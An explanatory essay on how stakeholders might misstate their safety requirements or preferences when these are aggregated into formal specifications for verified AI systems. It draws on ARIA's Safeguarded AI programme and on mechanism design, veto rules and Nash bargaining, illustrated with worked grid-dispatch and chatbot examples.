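# Strategic misreporting and truthful elicitation of AI safety requirements

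## How stakeholders' requirements become a formal specification

Strategic misreporting is deliberately misstating what one wants or knows in order to shift a collective decision. Economists have long analysed it in voting, auctions and the funding of public goods, as have social choice theorists, who study rules for turning many people's preferences into one decision. The problem arises in AI safety because some researchers want an AI system to act only after a mathematical proof that its behaviour stays within set limits, and would base those limits on requirements stated by many people and organisations, called stakeholders. Truthful elicitation means designing procedures under which stakeholders do best by stating their requirements honestly.

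### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls a family of such proposals "guaranteed safe AI". Each has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification formally states the behaviour and risk levels the system must keep to. The verifier checks a policy (a rule of behaviour for the AI system) against the specification within the world model, and produces either a proof that the policy complies or a bound on the probability of a violation. A policy that passes is called a certified policy.

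For an AI system that runs a power grid, the world model would contain the generators, the lines, the demand for power and the odds that each piece of equipment fails. The specification might require that a hospital's chance of losing power for more than a minute in any year stay below one in ten thousand. The verifier would have to show that a given policy meets this limit in every situation that the model allows.

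The guarantee holds only relative to the world model and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification over *n* steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in ten thousand per step, that probability is at least about 90% over a thousand steps. No comparable formula exists for a specification that misstates what people need. If the hospital exaggerates, the verifier can still produce a valid proof, but it proves only that the policy meets the exaggerated limit.

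Stakeholders' reports can enter the process at several points. The most obvious is the specification, which by Dalrymple and colleagues' definition must encode "societal risk criteria", ideally determined by collective deliberation. Their paper concentrates on the technical side and mostly leaves out how that deliberation would work. Reports also enter the world model, because its builders depend on domain experts for facts about equipment, demand and human behaviour. When several policies pass verification, somebody still has to choose among them, and reports can inform that choice too.

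Who gets to report is itself a political question. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) counts every affected party as a stakeholder, including the public at large. It accepts that advocacy groups or regulators may speak for people who lack the expertise, and that different groups may deserve different weights. Intermediaries make the honesty problem somewhat worse, since an organisation with professional staff can presumably work out more easily than a private citizen how statements will combine.

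### ARIA's call and the Safeguarded AI programme

The most direct attempt to build such a process is the £59m Safeguarded AI programme, funded by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme, which Dalrymple first directed, set out to build "gatekeepers", AI systems that check and constrain other AI systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list of theory projects describes the programme's proof certificates as efficiently checkable arguments that a controller, combined with a world model, satisfies its specification.

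ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (15 October 2024), the programme's call for proposals on sociotechnical integration, offered £3.4m to between two and six teams from economics, law and the social and political sciences, for up to 18 months. It named five open problems. One was finding tools or processes for deliberation, so that representative groups can decide together on specifications and acceptable risk thresholds. Another was "quantitative bargaining solutions", meaning formal rules for cases where stakeholders' goals and risk tolerances cannot be reconciled. ARIA's examples include methods for merging several "reach these states, avoid those" requirements into one score for the system's whole path, and methods for searching the Pareto frontier, the set of policies at which no stakeholder can gain unless another loses.

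Another problem was how to elicit societal risk curves. These curves plot the severity of accidents, in deaths, against how often accidents at least that severe occur. The nuclear and aviation industries use them to judge which risks are acceptable. The other two problems were about governing the organisations that develop the technology and distributing its economic benefits. None of the five problems concerned whether stakeholders would answer honestly.

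ARIA funded six teams, the maximum. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on this strand lists them:

- Markus Brill (University of Warwick), on aggregating safety preferences through social choice
- Aviv Ovadya (AI & Democracy Foundation), on deliberative specifications
- Cullen O'Keefe (Institute for Law & AI), on law-following AI
- Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe (Meaning Alignment Institute), on formal models of society
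- Alex Petropoulos (Centre for Future Generations), on the governance of AI research organisations
- Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe (University of Birmingham) with Yang Zhang (CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security), on verification that preserves privacy

Brill's project is the closest to the question of how to combine reports.

ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme around these teams. In ARIA's November 2025 interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so a dedicated team for that part was no longer worth its cost. Nora Ammann then succeeded him as programme director. Her revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moved the £18m for the cancelled part to mathematical tooling and gave a second reason for the change, that timely international agreement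 on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now has two technical areas, tooling and applications, and will end in late 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the applications money has gone first to cybersecurity, with £22m for eight projects, and a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, which include power grids, will not go ahead.

The sociotechnical work remains in the programme's stated plans. Ammann still lists "preference elicitation and aggregation" among the programme's leading concerns, and now names mechanism design, the branch of economics that deals with incentives to misreport, as one of the literatures to build on. However, the difficulty she describes is partial or uncertain information, not deliberate distortion. She also writes that as proofs become easier to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding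 assumptions". If she is right, progress on the verifier makes honest input more important. ARIA had expected to open a £1m second phase, on evaluating societal impacts, around late 2026. In mid-November 2026, its *Safeguarded AI* funding page listed only a cybersecurity call as open.

### A running example

Energy-system dispatch, which remains on Ammann's list of possible applications, is a convenient example. Suppose an AI system dispatches power on a regional grid, deciding which generators run and how much capacity stays in reserve for emergencies. The verifier has certified three policies. Policy A is the cheapest, B keeps the largest safety reserve, and C lies in between. The grid operator, a hospital and the local residents each have a stake in the choice. The table gives invented values for each policy, in a common unit.

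| | A (cheapest) | B (largest reserve) | C (intermediate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Hospital | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| Residents | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| **Total** | **11** | **11** | **15** |

A policy's social welfare is the sum of the stakeholders' values for it, and a rule that picks the policy with the highest social welfare selects C. C is also the residents' favourite, so they gain nothing by lying if everyone else is honest. The operator would gain 6 if the rule selected A instead, and the hospital would gain 3 if it selected B. All three policies are already certified, so a lie that changed the choice would not invalidate any proof.

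### What a stakeholder can report

The table shows each stakeholder's reported utilities, which are numbers for how much each outcome is worth to them. Adding these numbers together assumes that the operator's 10 and the hospital's 9 are in the same unit, which is easy to assume for money but hard for almost anything else.

A threshold report contains less information, stating only the lowest value, or the highest risk, at which the stakeholder accepts a policy. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026), each stakeholder has a utility for every option and a threshold, but answers only "accept" or "reject" when offered an option or a random mixture of options. The stakeholder accepts exactly when the expected utility reaches the threshold. A hospital with the values above and a threshold of 5 would reject an even mixture of A and B, worth 4.5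 to it, and accept one with 60% on B, worth 5.4. These answers do not reveal how intense a stakeholder's preferences are. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) points out that multiplying a stakeholder's utilities and threshold by the same positive number changes none of the answers.

Unlike a stated preference, a claim of fact such as "Our backup generators run for 48 hours" is true or false regardless of what the hospital wants, so it belongs in the world model. An inspector could test the claim, at least in principle, but nobody can directly observe that the hospital's utility for B is 9.

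Stakeholders' statements often mix requirements, factual estimates and bargaining positions. If the hospital declares that it cannot accept less than ten hours of reserve, the statement may contain a real threshold, an estimate of how long its generators last, and an opening bid. Outsiders will struggle to separate these. As Teh and Goldberg note, a safety team's thresholds may be confidential or hard to articulate, and a regulator's may exist only in legal text.

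A false report is a misreport only if the stakeholder makes it to shift the outcome. It may instead be an honest error. The hospital's engineers may have misread a maintenance log, or its managers may not know exactly where their limit lies. Teh and Goldberg assume exact answers in their main analysis, but they concede that human reviewers may be uncertain near their boundary, and they extend their results to answers that flip independently at random. Asking enough questions corrects for random errors of this kind, but repeating a question doesn't correct a strategic misreport, because the stakeholder gives the same false answer every time.

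The three parties in the table rank the policies differently, and all may be telling the truth. People can also disagree honestly about facts, which the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues can partly accommodate because it allows a set or a probability distribution of world models instead of a single one. But honest disagreement, error and strategic misreporting can look identical from outside. A hospital may demand a very large reserve because it is cautious, mistaken or misreporting strategically, and better questionnaires help only if it is mistaken.

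### Mechanisms and the incentive to tell the truth

Mechanism design studies strategic reporting like the hospital's. A mechanism is a fixed rule that turns everyone's reports into an outcome, and sometimes into payments. For example, adding up the reported values for each option and choosing the option with the highest total is a mechanism, provided it includes a rule for ties.

Write $v_i$ for the true values of stakeholder $i$, $r_i$ for any report that $i$ might make instead, $r_{-i}$ for the reports of all the others, and $f$ for the mechanism. The mechanism is strategyproof if, for every stakeholder, every set of true values and every combination of reports,

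$$v_i\big(f(v_i, r_{-i})\big) \;\ge\; v_i\big(f(r_i, r_{-i})\big).$$

The left side is what $i$ gets from reporting truthfully, and the right side is what $i$ gets from the alternative report, both measured by $i$'s true values. If the mechanism includes payments, $i$'s payment under each report is subtracted from the corresponding side. The condition is strict because it must hold whatever the others report, even if their reports are false or foolish. A stakeholder can therefore see that honesty is safe without predicting what the others will report. The same idea applies to thresholds and claims of fact, where the honest report is the true threshold or the actual belief.

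Approximate strategyproofness relaxes the inequality by a stated small amount ε:

$$v_i\big(f(v_i, r_{-i})\big) \;\ge\; v_i\big(f(r_i, r_{-i})\big) - \varepsilon.$$

No stakeholder can then gain more than ε by misreporting. Whether that is small depends on the stakeholder. In the grid example, an ε of 1 is a tenth of the distance between the operator's best and worst policies, but a quarter of the distance between the residents' best and worst.

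Bayesian incentive compatibility relaxes the condition in another way. Truth-telling has to be best only on average, given what $i$ believes about the others' true values $v_{-i}$ and provided that the others are truthful:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[v_i(f(v_i, v_{-i})) \mid v_i\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[v_i(f(r_i, v_{-i})) \mid v_i\big].$$

Every strategyproof mechanism satisfies this condition, and so do many others, but the condition depends on what stakeholders believe about each other. An operator who has negotiated with the same hospital for twenty years may know its position almost exactly, and a rule that rewards honest reporting when the operator faces an average hospital may not reward it when the operator faces this one.

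A mechanism can involve months of deliberation, offers and counter-offers, but the revelation principle lets theorists concentrate on direct mechanisms, in which stakeholders only state their preferences and information. Whatever outcomes a mechanism produces in equilibrium, a direct mechanism can produce the same outcomes with truth-telling as an equilibrium. It does this by applying each stakeholder's equilibrium strategy from the original mechanism to the preferences and information they report. If a stakeholder could gain by lying, they could also have gained by changing strategy in the original mechanism, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium.

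By the revelation principle, impossibility results for direct mechanisms also apply to indirect ones. These results include the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which severely limits strategyproof choice among three or more outcomes. However, the principle does not account for the effort of reporting complete preferences. Choo and colleagues observe that actual approval processes require only a judgement on whether a proposed deployment is acceptable, not a complete utility function over all possible outcomes.

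## Overstating a minimum safety standard

Under the simplest yes-or-no approval rule, each stakeholder has a minimum standard, and a policy goes ahead only if it meets all of them. This rule protects a hospital well against a dangerous grid policy. It also lets the hospital block policies it could accept, in the hope of a better offer, and nobody can overrule it.

### How a developer finds a policy that everyone accepts

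The most developed procedure of this type for AI comes from Choo and colleagues. A developer has a short menu of options and may deploy a lottery, which randomly sends a fixed share of traffic to each option. This makes compromises possible. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) describes a chatbot with two versions. The strict version replies harmfully to 0.2% of risky prompts and refuses 12% of harmless requests. The lenient version's rates are 1% and 2%. A safety team tolerates at most 0.5% harmful replies and a hospital tolerates at most 9% refusals, so the safety team rejects the lenient version and the hospital rejects the strict one. If two thirds of conversations go to the strict version, the rates are about 0.47% and 8.7%, and both accept.

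Choo and colleagues illustrate their procedure with three options and three stakeholders:

| | Option $s_1$ | Option $s_2$ | Option $s_3$ | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stakeholder 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Stakeholder 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Stakeholder 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

No single option is acceptable to every stakeholder, but they all accept a lottery that selects $s_1$ with 25% probability, $s_2$ with 60% and $s_3$ with 15%. This lottery is worth 0.64, 0.725 and 0.32 to the three stakeholders, respectively.

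The developer doesn't see this table and can only ask whether a given lottery is acceptable. A stakeholder's acceptable lotteries all lie on one side of a straight boundary, because expected utility is linear in the probabilities. To learn the boundary, the developer first asks about each option alone. The developer then mixes a rejected option with an accepted one and uses binary search to find the smallest share of the accepted option that makes the mixture acceptable. With $m$ options, $m-1$ of these turning points determine the boundary.

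Stakeholder 2, for example, accepts only $s_2$ on its own. In a mixture with $s_1$ it needs at least 62.5% of $s_2$, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.7, and in a mixture with $s_3$ it needs at least 40%. The search can end only if the values are discrete, so Choo and colleagues assume that all utilities and thresholds are multiples of some small ε. If ε is 0.01, finding each turning point takes about 14 questions, and finding stakeholder 2's whole boundary takes about 31.

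Their main algorithm avoids learning every boundary. It proposes a lottery, looks for a stakeholder who rejects it, learns only that stakeholder's boundary, and proposes a new lottery that respects all the boundaries learned so far. Among the lotteries still possible, it always picks the one with the most weight on $s_1$, then on $s_2$. In the example it goes like this:

1. The developer proposes $s_1$ alone. Stakeholder 1 accepts and stakeholder 2 rejects, so the developer learns stakeholder 2's boundary.
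2. The next proposal is 37.5% $s_1$ and 62.5% $s_2$. Stakeholder 1 accepts and stakeholder 3 rejects, so the developer learns stakeholder 3's boundary.
3. The third proposal is about 29.7% $s_1$, 57.8% $s_2$ and 12.5% $s_3$. Stakeholder 1 accepts, and the search ends.

Stakeholder 1 has answered three questions without revealing its boundary. With $n$ stakeholders, the number of questions grows in proportion to $n^2 + nm\log(1/\varepsilon)$ in the worst case. A randomised version lowers the expected number when stakeholders greatly outnumber options, but Choo and colleagues prove that growth in proportion to $n$ is unavoidable.

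These counts all assume truthful answers. Choo and colleagues note that thresholds resemble the participation constraints of mechanism design, but they "deliberately abstract away strategic reporting and incentive issues". Faking a threshold is easy. To claim 0.80 instead of 0.70, stakeholder 2 keeps answering no until the share of $s_2$ reaches 75% in the mixture with $s_1$ and 60% in the mixture with $s_3$. These answers are consistent with a real boundary, so nothing in them gives the lie away, and the developer never questions a stakeholder again after learning its boundary. (Stakeholder 2 could also tilt the boundary by misstating its utilities, but shifting the threshold is enough here.)

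### Two exaggerations that cannot both succeed

How far can each stakeholder go? Write $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ for the probabilities of the three options. Stakeholder 3's standard requires $x_3 \ge 0.125$. Because the probabilities add up to one, the lottery is worth $0.6 + 0.4(x_1 - x_3)$ to stakeholder 1 and $1 - 0.8x_1 - 0.5x_3$ to stakeholder 2. Extra weight on $s_3$ hurts both of them, so $x_3 = 0.125$ leaves them the most room. If stakeholder 1 claims the threshold $t_1$ and stakeholder 2 claims $t_2$, neither below the true value, some lottery satisfies everyone exactly when

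$$2(t_1 - 0.60) + (t_2 - 0.70) \;\le\; 0.1375.$$

If stakeholder 2 is honest, stakeholder 1 can claim anything up to 0.66875, or 0.66 on a scale with steps of 0.01. If stakeholder 1 is honest, stakeholder 2 can claim up to 0.8375, so it can claim 0.80. But if stakeholder 1 claims 0.66 and stakeholder 2 claims 0.80, the left side is 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.22, and no lottery satisfies all three.

Whether a feasible exaggeration benefits the stakeholder who makes it depends on how the developer chooses among acceptable lotteries. Choo and colleagues' tie-break favours $s_1$, stakeholder 1's favourite. The table compares this tie-break with the same rule relabelled to put $s_2$ first. Each cell gives the true value to stakeholder 1, then to stakeholder 2.

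| Claimed thresholds | $s_1$ first | $s_2$ first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 and 0.70 (both honest) | 0.669, 0.700 | 0.600, 0.838 |
| 0.66 and 0.70 | 0.669, 0.700 | 0.660, 0.718 |
| 0.60 and 0.80 | 0.619, 0.800 | 0.600, 0.838 |
| 0.66 and 0.80 | no lottery | no lottery |

When $s_1$ is listed first, stakeholder 1 already gets the most it can by telling the truth. Claiming 0.66 raises only the value it can count on, from 0.60 to 0.66. Stakeholder 2 gains 0.10 by lying, and stakeholder 1 loses half that amount. When $s_2$ is listed first, stakeholder 1 gains 0.06 by lying and stakeholder 2 has nothing to gain. So the arbitrary order of the options determines which stakeholder has a reason to exaggerate.

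A stakeholder still benefits from a higher guarantee when the other may be exaggerating too. If stakeholder 1 publicly commits to 0.66, the most that stakeholder 2 can claim without preventing agreement drops from 0.83 to 0.71. Each therefore wants to commit first and make the other give way. Game theorists call this a game of chicken, and playing it deliberately is called brinkmanship. If both commit before hearing the other's claim, the search fails even though their true requirements leave plenty of room for agreement. This can happen even when neither is reckless, because each may know the other's true threshold exactly and choose a claim that would allow agreement if the other reported honestly.

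When the search fails, the algorithm certifies that no lottery is acceptable to everyone, and Choo and colleagues recommend changing the menu, for instance by adding mitigations, instead of searching longer. In this case no lottery meets all the stakeholders' claims, but at least one would meet their true requirements, so engineers could spend months on mitigations that nobody needs. The algorithm can also identify a small group of stakeholders whose claims conflict. Here any two of the claims are compatible, so the group would include all three stakeholders, even stakeholder 3, who was honest, and an auditor could not tell from it who had exaggerated.

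A coarser scale would help a little, but it is a poor remedy because it also makes honest reports less precise. Choo and colleagues set ε to 0.1 in their example. On that scale, stakeholder 1's smallest possible exaggeration is 0.7, which exceeds its ceiling, but stakeholder 2 could still claim 0.8.

### Leaving somebody's standard unmet

A developer who can't satisfy every stakeholder may still have to deploy something. If a regulator in the chatbot example caps harmful replies at 0.3%, at least 87.5% of conversations must go to the strict version, but the hospital accepts at most 70%. For such cases, Teh and Goldberg look for the lottery that the fewest stakeholders reject.

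Counting rejections makes excessive claims riskier, because the developer may give up the standard of a stakeholder who asks for more than the others can accommodate. This risk grows when many others agree among themselves. But after the claims of 0.66 and 0.80, the developer can satisfy any two of the three stakeholders, so the tie-break might sacrifice the honest one. If stakeholder 2 alone claims 0.80, nobody rejects the resulting lottery, so counting rejections doesn't deter that lie.

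In their other paper on this problem, Teh and Goldberg measure how far a lottery lies beyond each stakeholder's boundary, and minimise an average of these distances. This seems worse for honesty because, if the developer minimises the sum of squared distances, for example, an unsatisfied stakeholder can increase its measured distance by moving its claimed boundary further out, which pulls the compromise towards it.

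The problem may shrink when the population is very large. Teh and Goldberg show that when the developer questions a random sample, the sample size needed for a given error rate does not depend on the number of stakeholders. Any one of a million customers is then unlikely to be questioned, and has little influence if they are. A developer who always consults the same internal teams does not get this benefit, and gives those teams repeated chances to exaggerate. Teh and Goldberg leave persistent or adversarial errors, which would include strategic lies, to "a different model".

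### Vetoes that depend on a group's size

Under a unanimity rule, a single stakeholder can block every option. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) instead ties the power to block to the size of the objecting group. Each stakeholder reports a utility for every option and which ones they accept. The result is the set of options with "societal consent", which may be empty. Choosing among them is left to a later decision. ARIA funded the paper through its project on aggregating safety preferences.

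Their basic rule is the Disapproval Veto Core, an adaptation of the economist Hervé Moulin's proportional veto core. Suppose there are $n$ stakeholders, and let $\mu_S(c)$ be the share of the menu that every member of a group $S$ strictly prefers to option $c$. The group blocks $c$ if none of its members accepts $c$ and

$$\mu_S(c) > 1 - \frac{|S|}{n}.$$

A third of the stakeholders can therefore block an option only if they all prefer more than two thirds of the menu to it. The condition that no member accepts $c$ stops stakeholders from helping to block an option they say is tolerable. But the rule doesn't check whether stakeholders truthfully report what they find tolerable.

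In the grid example, a party can exploit this by lying. Suppose the operator accepts A and C, the hospital accepts B and C, and the residents accept all three. The hospital prefers two of the three policies, B and C, to A. A lone objector can block a policy only if it prefers more than two thirds of the menu to that policy, so the hospital cannot block A. The operator alone cannot block B either. All three policies therefore receive consent. If the grid authority then picks the cheapest, it picks A, which is worth 1 to the residents.

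Now the residents declare A unacceptable. They do rank it last, so their only lie is about whether they accept it. The residents and the hospital can together rule out A if they prefer just over one third of the menu to it. They prefer two thirds, so A is ruled out. The cheapest remaining policy is C, which is worth 5 to the residents and 6 to the hospital, while the operator's value falls from 10 to 4.

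This lie raises social welfare from 11 to 15, but only by luck, because the rule doesn't account for how much the operator loses. If A were worth 20 to the operator, the same lie would work just as well and lower social welfare from 21 to 15.

Dong and colleagues prefer a variant, the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, which compares the objectors with the number of stakeholders who accept the option, written $a(c)$. The group blocks $c$ if none of its members accepts $c$ and

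$$\frac{|S|}{a(c)} > 1 - \mu_S(c).$$

An option that nobody accepts is automatically excluded. Among 100 stakeholders, a group of 10 can rule out 10% of the options under the Disapproval Veto Core and about 11% under the variant. A group of 40 can rule out 40% and 67%, respectively. The variant also guarantees that each remaining option is acceptable to at least half of the stakeholders.

With honest reports in the grid example, one party objects to A and two accept it. This ratio of one half exceeds one third, so the hospital blocks A without help and the residents no longer need to lie. But if the hospital could actually accept A, it could also block A alone by objecting falsely, whereas under the Disapproval Veto Core it would need another party's help.

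Another rule in the paper compares options in pairs. A stakeholder who accepts only one of the two counts as voting for it, and if a stakeholder rejects both, their ranking decides. An option survives if it can reach every other option through a chain of pairwise wins or ties. In the grid example, all three stakeholders accept C, so honest reports leave only C. If the operator falsely rejects C, A ties with both B and C, and all three options survive. A is then the cheapest survivor, and the operator gains 6. Dong and colleagues recommend applying this comparison only to the options that survive the Approval-Weighted Veto Core. The operator's lie then fails because the hospital has already removed A.

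They assume truthful voters and leave incentives to future work, but their experiments hint at how much room there is for false objections. For each option that a rule selected, they calculated how far they could scale up everyone's veto power before some group could block it. With the Disapproval Veto Core, the most vulnerable selected option typically had almost no margin in three of the five datasets. The median factor was 1.04 for political elections, 1.00 for kidney allocation and 1.03 for dilemmas about self-driving cars. It was 1.75 where people judged AI answers to ethical prompts. A few false objections might therefore change many decisions, but scaling up veto power isn't the same as adding objectors, and nobody has tested the effect of adding objectors on these data.

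### When a false veto costs its author something

A false rejection is tempting when it leads to a better offer. *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments* (2026) describes an experimental design that removes this temptation. A participant lists the products that she prefers to a fixed outside option. When a product comes up, she gets it if it is on her list and the outside option if it isn't. Leaving off a product that she prefers to the outside option, or listing one that she likes less, can only make her worse off.

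Approval procedures for AI usually lack this property, since after a rejection the developer looks for something the objector likes better. A single final offer would restore it. Suppose the grid authority offers A, and any rejection keeps the old control system, worth 1 to the operator, 1 to the hospital and nothing to the residents. The residents would then lose 1 by falsely rejecting A. But the hospital, to which A is worth nothing, would honestly reject it, and the grid would keep a system worth 2 in total, although C is worth 15.

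If the developer keeps searching, the risk of exaggerating depends largely on the disagreement point, which is what each stakeholder gets if the search fails. Choo and colleagues suggest that stakeholders often judge a proposal against the system already in use, so that the threshold is the value of that system. In their example, with $s_1$ first, stakeholder 2 then risks nothing by exaggerating, because it gets exactly 0.70 both when it is honest and when the search fails. Stakeholder 1 would bear the loss, falling from 0.669 to 0.60. This is awkward because comparison with the current system is probably the most natural way to set a threshold.

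The calculation changes if the threshold comes from a legal or professional standard and a breakdown would leave stakeholder 2 well below it, for example at 0.20. Claiming 0.80 then risks losing 0.50 to gain 0.10, which is worthwhile on average only if stakeholder 2 is more than five-sixths sure that the others have left enough room. Keeping thresholds confidential makes it harder to be that sure. This should discourage careful stakeholders from exaggerating, but it will also lead to more breakdowns caused by those who guess wrongly.

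When vetoes are limited, overstating has another kind of drawback, because a veto used on a tolerable option is no longer available against a bad one. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) describes Dennis Mueller's "voting by veto", in which the menu has one more option than there are voters, and each voter in turn strikes one out. Suppose the old control system is added to the grid menu, and the hospital goes first, then the operator, then the residents. If each strikes its worst remaining option, A, B and the old system are removed, and C wins. If the hospital instead strikes C, hoping B will win, the operator strikes B, the residents strike the old system, and A wins. The hospital then gets 0 instead of 6, and no other first veto would have given it more than 6.

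Budgets don't always make honesty the best strategy. Ianovski and Kondratev report that truth-telling may fail to be an equilibrium under voting by veto, but that equally sophisticated voters can be expected to elect the same option as sincere ones. This is reassuring only if stakeholders are equally sophisticated, and a grid operator with a regulatory affairs department may be better at strategic voting than a residents' association. The difficulty of working out when to misreport can't be relied on to prevent it either. For Moulin's original veto core, their paper gives an efficient algorithm for determining whether a false ranking would help a pessimistic voter, who judges the surviving options by the worst of them.

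Repeated negotiations can either discourage or encourage exaggeration. AI developers seek approval again for each new version, and a stakeholder who once insisted on 0.80 and then settled for 0.71 will find it harder to bluff next time. But earlier rounds also reveal the others' limits, so an exaggerator can claim a minimum just below the highest they would accept, and a reputation for never backing down may be worth more than any single agreement. Choo and colleagues propose using past reviews to question the most likely objectors first. This saves questions but neither rewards nor punishes anyone, because their tie-break reaches the same lottery regardless of the order of questioning. Repetition would favour honesty only if the other stakeholders later learned what the exaggerator really needed, which yes-or-no answers never reveal.

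## Distorting utilities in bargaining and welfare sums

Numerical reports, unlike yes-or-no answers, let a rule account for how strongly people feel. But a stakeholder can misstate any of the numbers, and can often gain by doing so without threatening a breakdown in bargaining.

### Adding up the reported values

The simplest numerical rule selects the policy with the highest total of reported values. If everyone reports honestly in the grid example, the rule selects C, which totals 15, while each of the other policies totals 11. If the operator reports 15 for A instead of 10, A's total rises to 16 and the rule selects A. The operator's true value rises from 4 to 10, the hospital loses 6, the residents lose 4, and social welfare falls from 15 to 11.

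The hospital can reply by claiming 15 for B, which brings B's total to 17, and the operator can then claim more still. A rival can outbid any claim, so this contest has no equilibrium. Capping the reports stops the escalation but doesn't recover the lost information. Suppose the cap is 20, and each stakeholder claims 20 for its favourite and nothing for the other two policies. All three totals are then 20, so the tie-break decides, and the reports show only which policy each stakeholder likes most.

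Charging the operator for the loss its claim imposes on the others would make the lie unprofitable. A rule without payments needs another defence, and the obvious one is to stop anyone from gaining influence by reporting bigger numbers.

### Rescaling every report

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, give a theoretical basis for such a rule. It rescales each stakeholder's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, and then adds them up. Dhillon and Mertens show that it is the only rule to satisfy a weakened version of the conditions that the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed for combining individual preferences. Honest reports in the grid example become:

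| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Hospital | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Residents | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| **Total** | **1** | **1.25** | **2.07** |

Reporting 15 for A now gains the operator nothing. A still counts as 1, so the report only lowers the operator's figure for C from 0.40 to 0.27, and C stays far ahead. Even if the operator reported 0 for C, C would still win with 1.67. On its own, the hospital can't stop C from winning either. If both report 0 for C, however, C's total falls to 1 and B, the operator's worst policy, wins.

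The residents' strong support for C provides most of the protection here. Suppose that only the operator and the hospital report, and that ties go to A. With honest reports, A and B each total 1 and C wins with 1.07. The operator only needs to lower its reported value for C from 4 to 3.3 to make A win, because C then no longer leads and the tie-break selects A. The hospital could respond by rating C as highly as B, which would make C win again. But if the operator reports 0 for C, C's total drops to 0.67, and the hospital can raise it only to 1, so A wins the tie.

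Rescaling therefore prevents the lie of overstating the value of a favourite option, but not the lie of understating the value of the compromise. It also discards some true information. If A really were worth 20 to the operator, summing truthful reports would select A, with a total of 21. After rescaling, the rule selects C and social welfare is 15, because the rule treats a true 20 the same as a false one.

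The choice of which policies to include can also change the result. Suppose the two honest reporters from before also consider a policy D, worth nothing to the operator and −9 to the hospital. Nobody would choose D, but it stretches the hospital's scale, so that A now counts as 0.5 for the hospital and C as 0.83. The totals become 1.5 for A and 1.23 for C, and A wins without any false report. Dhillon and Mertens accept this dependence on other options in order to compare strengths of preference between people. In a safety process, it lets whoever drafts the list of policies steer the result.

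### Nash bargaining over a risk allowance

Nash bargaining is a more established way to avoid comparing units. The mathematician John Nash proposed it in 1950, and Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, surveys what followed. Let $u_i$ be stakeholder $i$'s utility from an agreement and $d_i$ their utility at the disagreement point. Among the agreements that leave nobody below $d_i$, the rule picks the one that maximises the product of the gains:

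$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2)\cdots(u_n - d_n).$$

If a stakeholder doubles all their utilities, the Nash product doubles for every agreement, so the choice stays the same. Nash proved that his rule is the only one with this property that also never picks an agreement that could be improved for one party without hurting another, treats parties in identical positions alike, and keeps its choice when unchosen agreements are removed.

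Suppose a regulator allows one unit of outage risk, which two neighbouring grid operators, North and South, must divide. A larger share lets an operator run its network more cheaply. North's share is $x$ and its true utility is $\sqrt{x}$, so each extra bit of allowance is worth less to it than the last. South's utility is $1-x$, the size of its own share. If they fail to agree, both get a utility of 0.

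With honest reports, the rule maximises $\sqrt{x}\,(1-x)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $1-x = 2x$, so North gets one third. If North instead claims that its utility is $x$, the rule maximises $x(1-x)$ and North gets one half. Its true utility rises from 0.58 to 0.71, and South's falls from 0.67 to 0.50.

The table gives North's share for each combination of two possible reports. Kıbrıs sets out the same calculation for a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a country that wants to join it.

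| | South reports $1-x$ | South reports $\sqrt{1-x}$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North reports $x$ | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| North reports $\sqrt{x}$ | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Whatever South reports, North does better by reporting $x$. South likewise does better by reporting $1-x$, which happens to be the truth.

### Why caution is expensive

A party with a utility like $\sqrt{x}$ is risk-averse and prefers half a unit for certain to an even chance of the whole unit or nothing. A party with a linear utility is indifferent between them. North therefore lies by claiming to be less risk-averse than it is. The operator did much the same when it understated the value of policy C, because a party that values the compromise less is more willing to gamble on getting A.

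The Nash rule rewards this because a breakdown is the worst that can happen to either party. At an even split, gaining another hundredth of a unit would raise North's true utility by about 1%, so North should accept at most about a 1% chance of breakdown to get it. The same gain would raise South's utility by about 2%, so South can accept up to about a 2% chance. Nash's solution is the split at which these two percentages are equal. With honest reports, North gets one third, and both percentages are about 1.5%.

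In 1981, Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved the general result that when a bargainer becomes more risk-averse, the opponent's outcome improves under both Nash's rule and a rival rule by Kalai and Smorodinsky. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, restate the theorems and show that they are fragile, because they require the bargainer to be more averse to every gamble. They construct bargainers who are more cautious about all gambles except those that could end in breakdown or something nearly as bad, yet do better against every opponent.

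This makes the lie harder to catch. An auditor might test whether North is as bold as it claims by offering it hypothetical gambles between comfortable shares. North could answer cautiously and truthfully, and exaggerate only its indifference to having no agreement, which is what affects the outcome.

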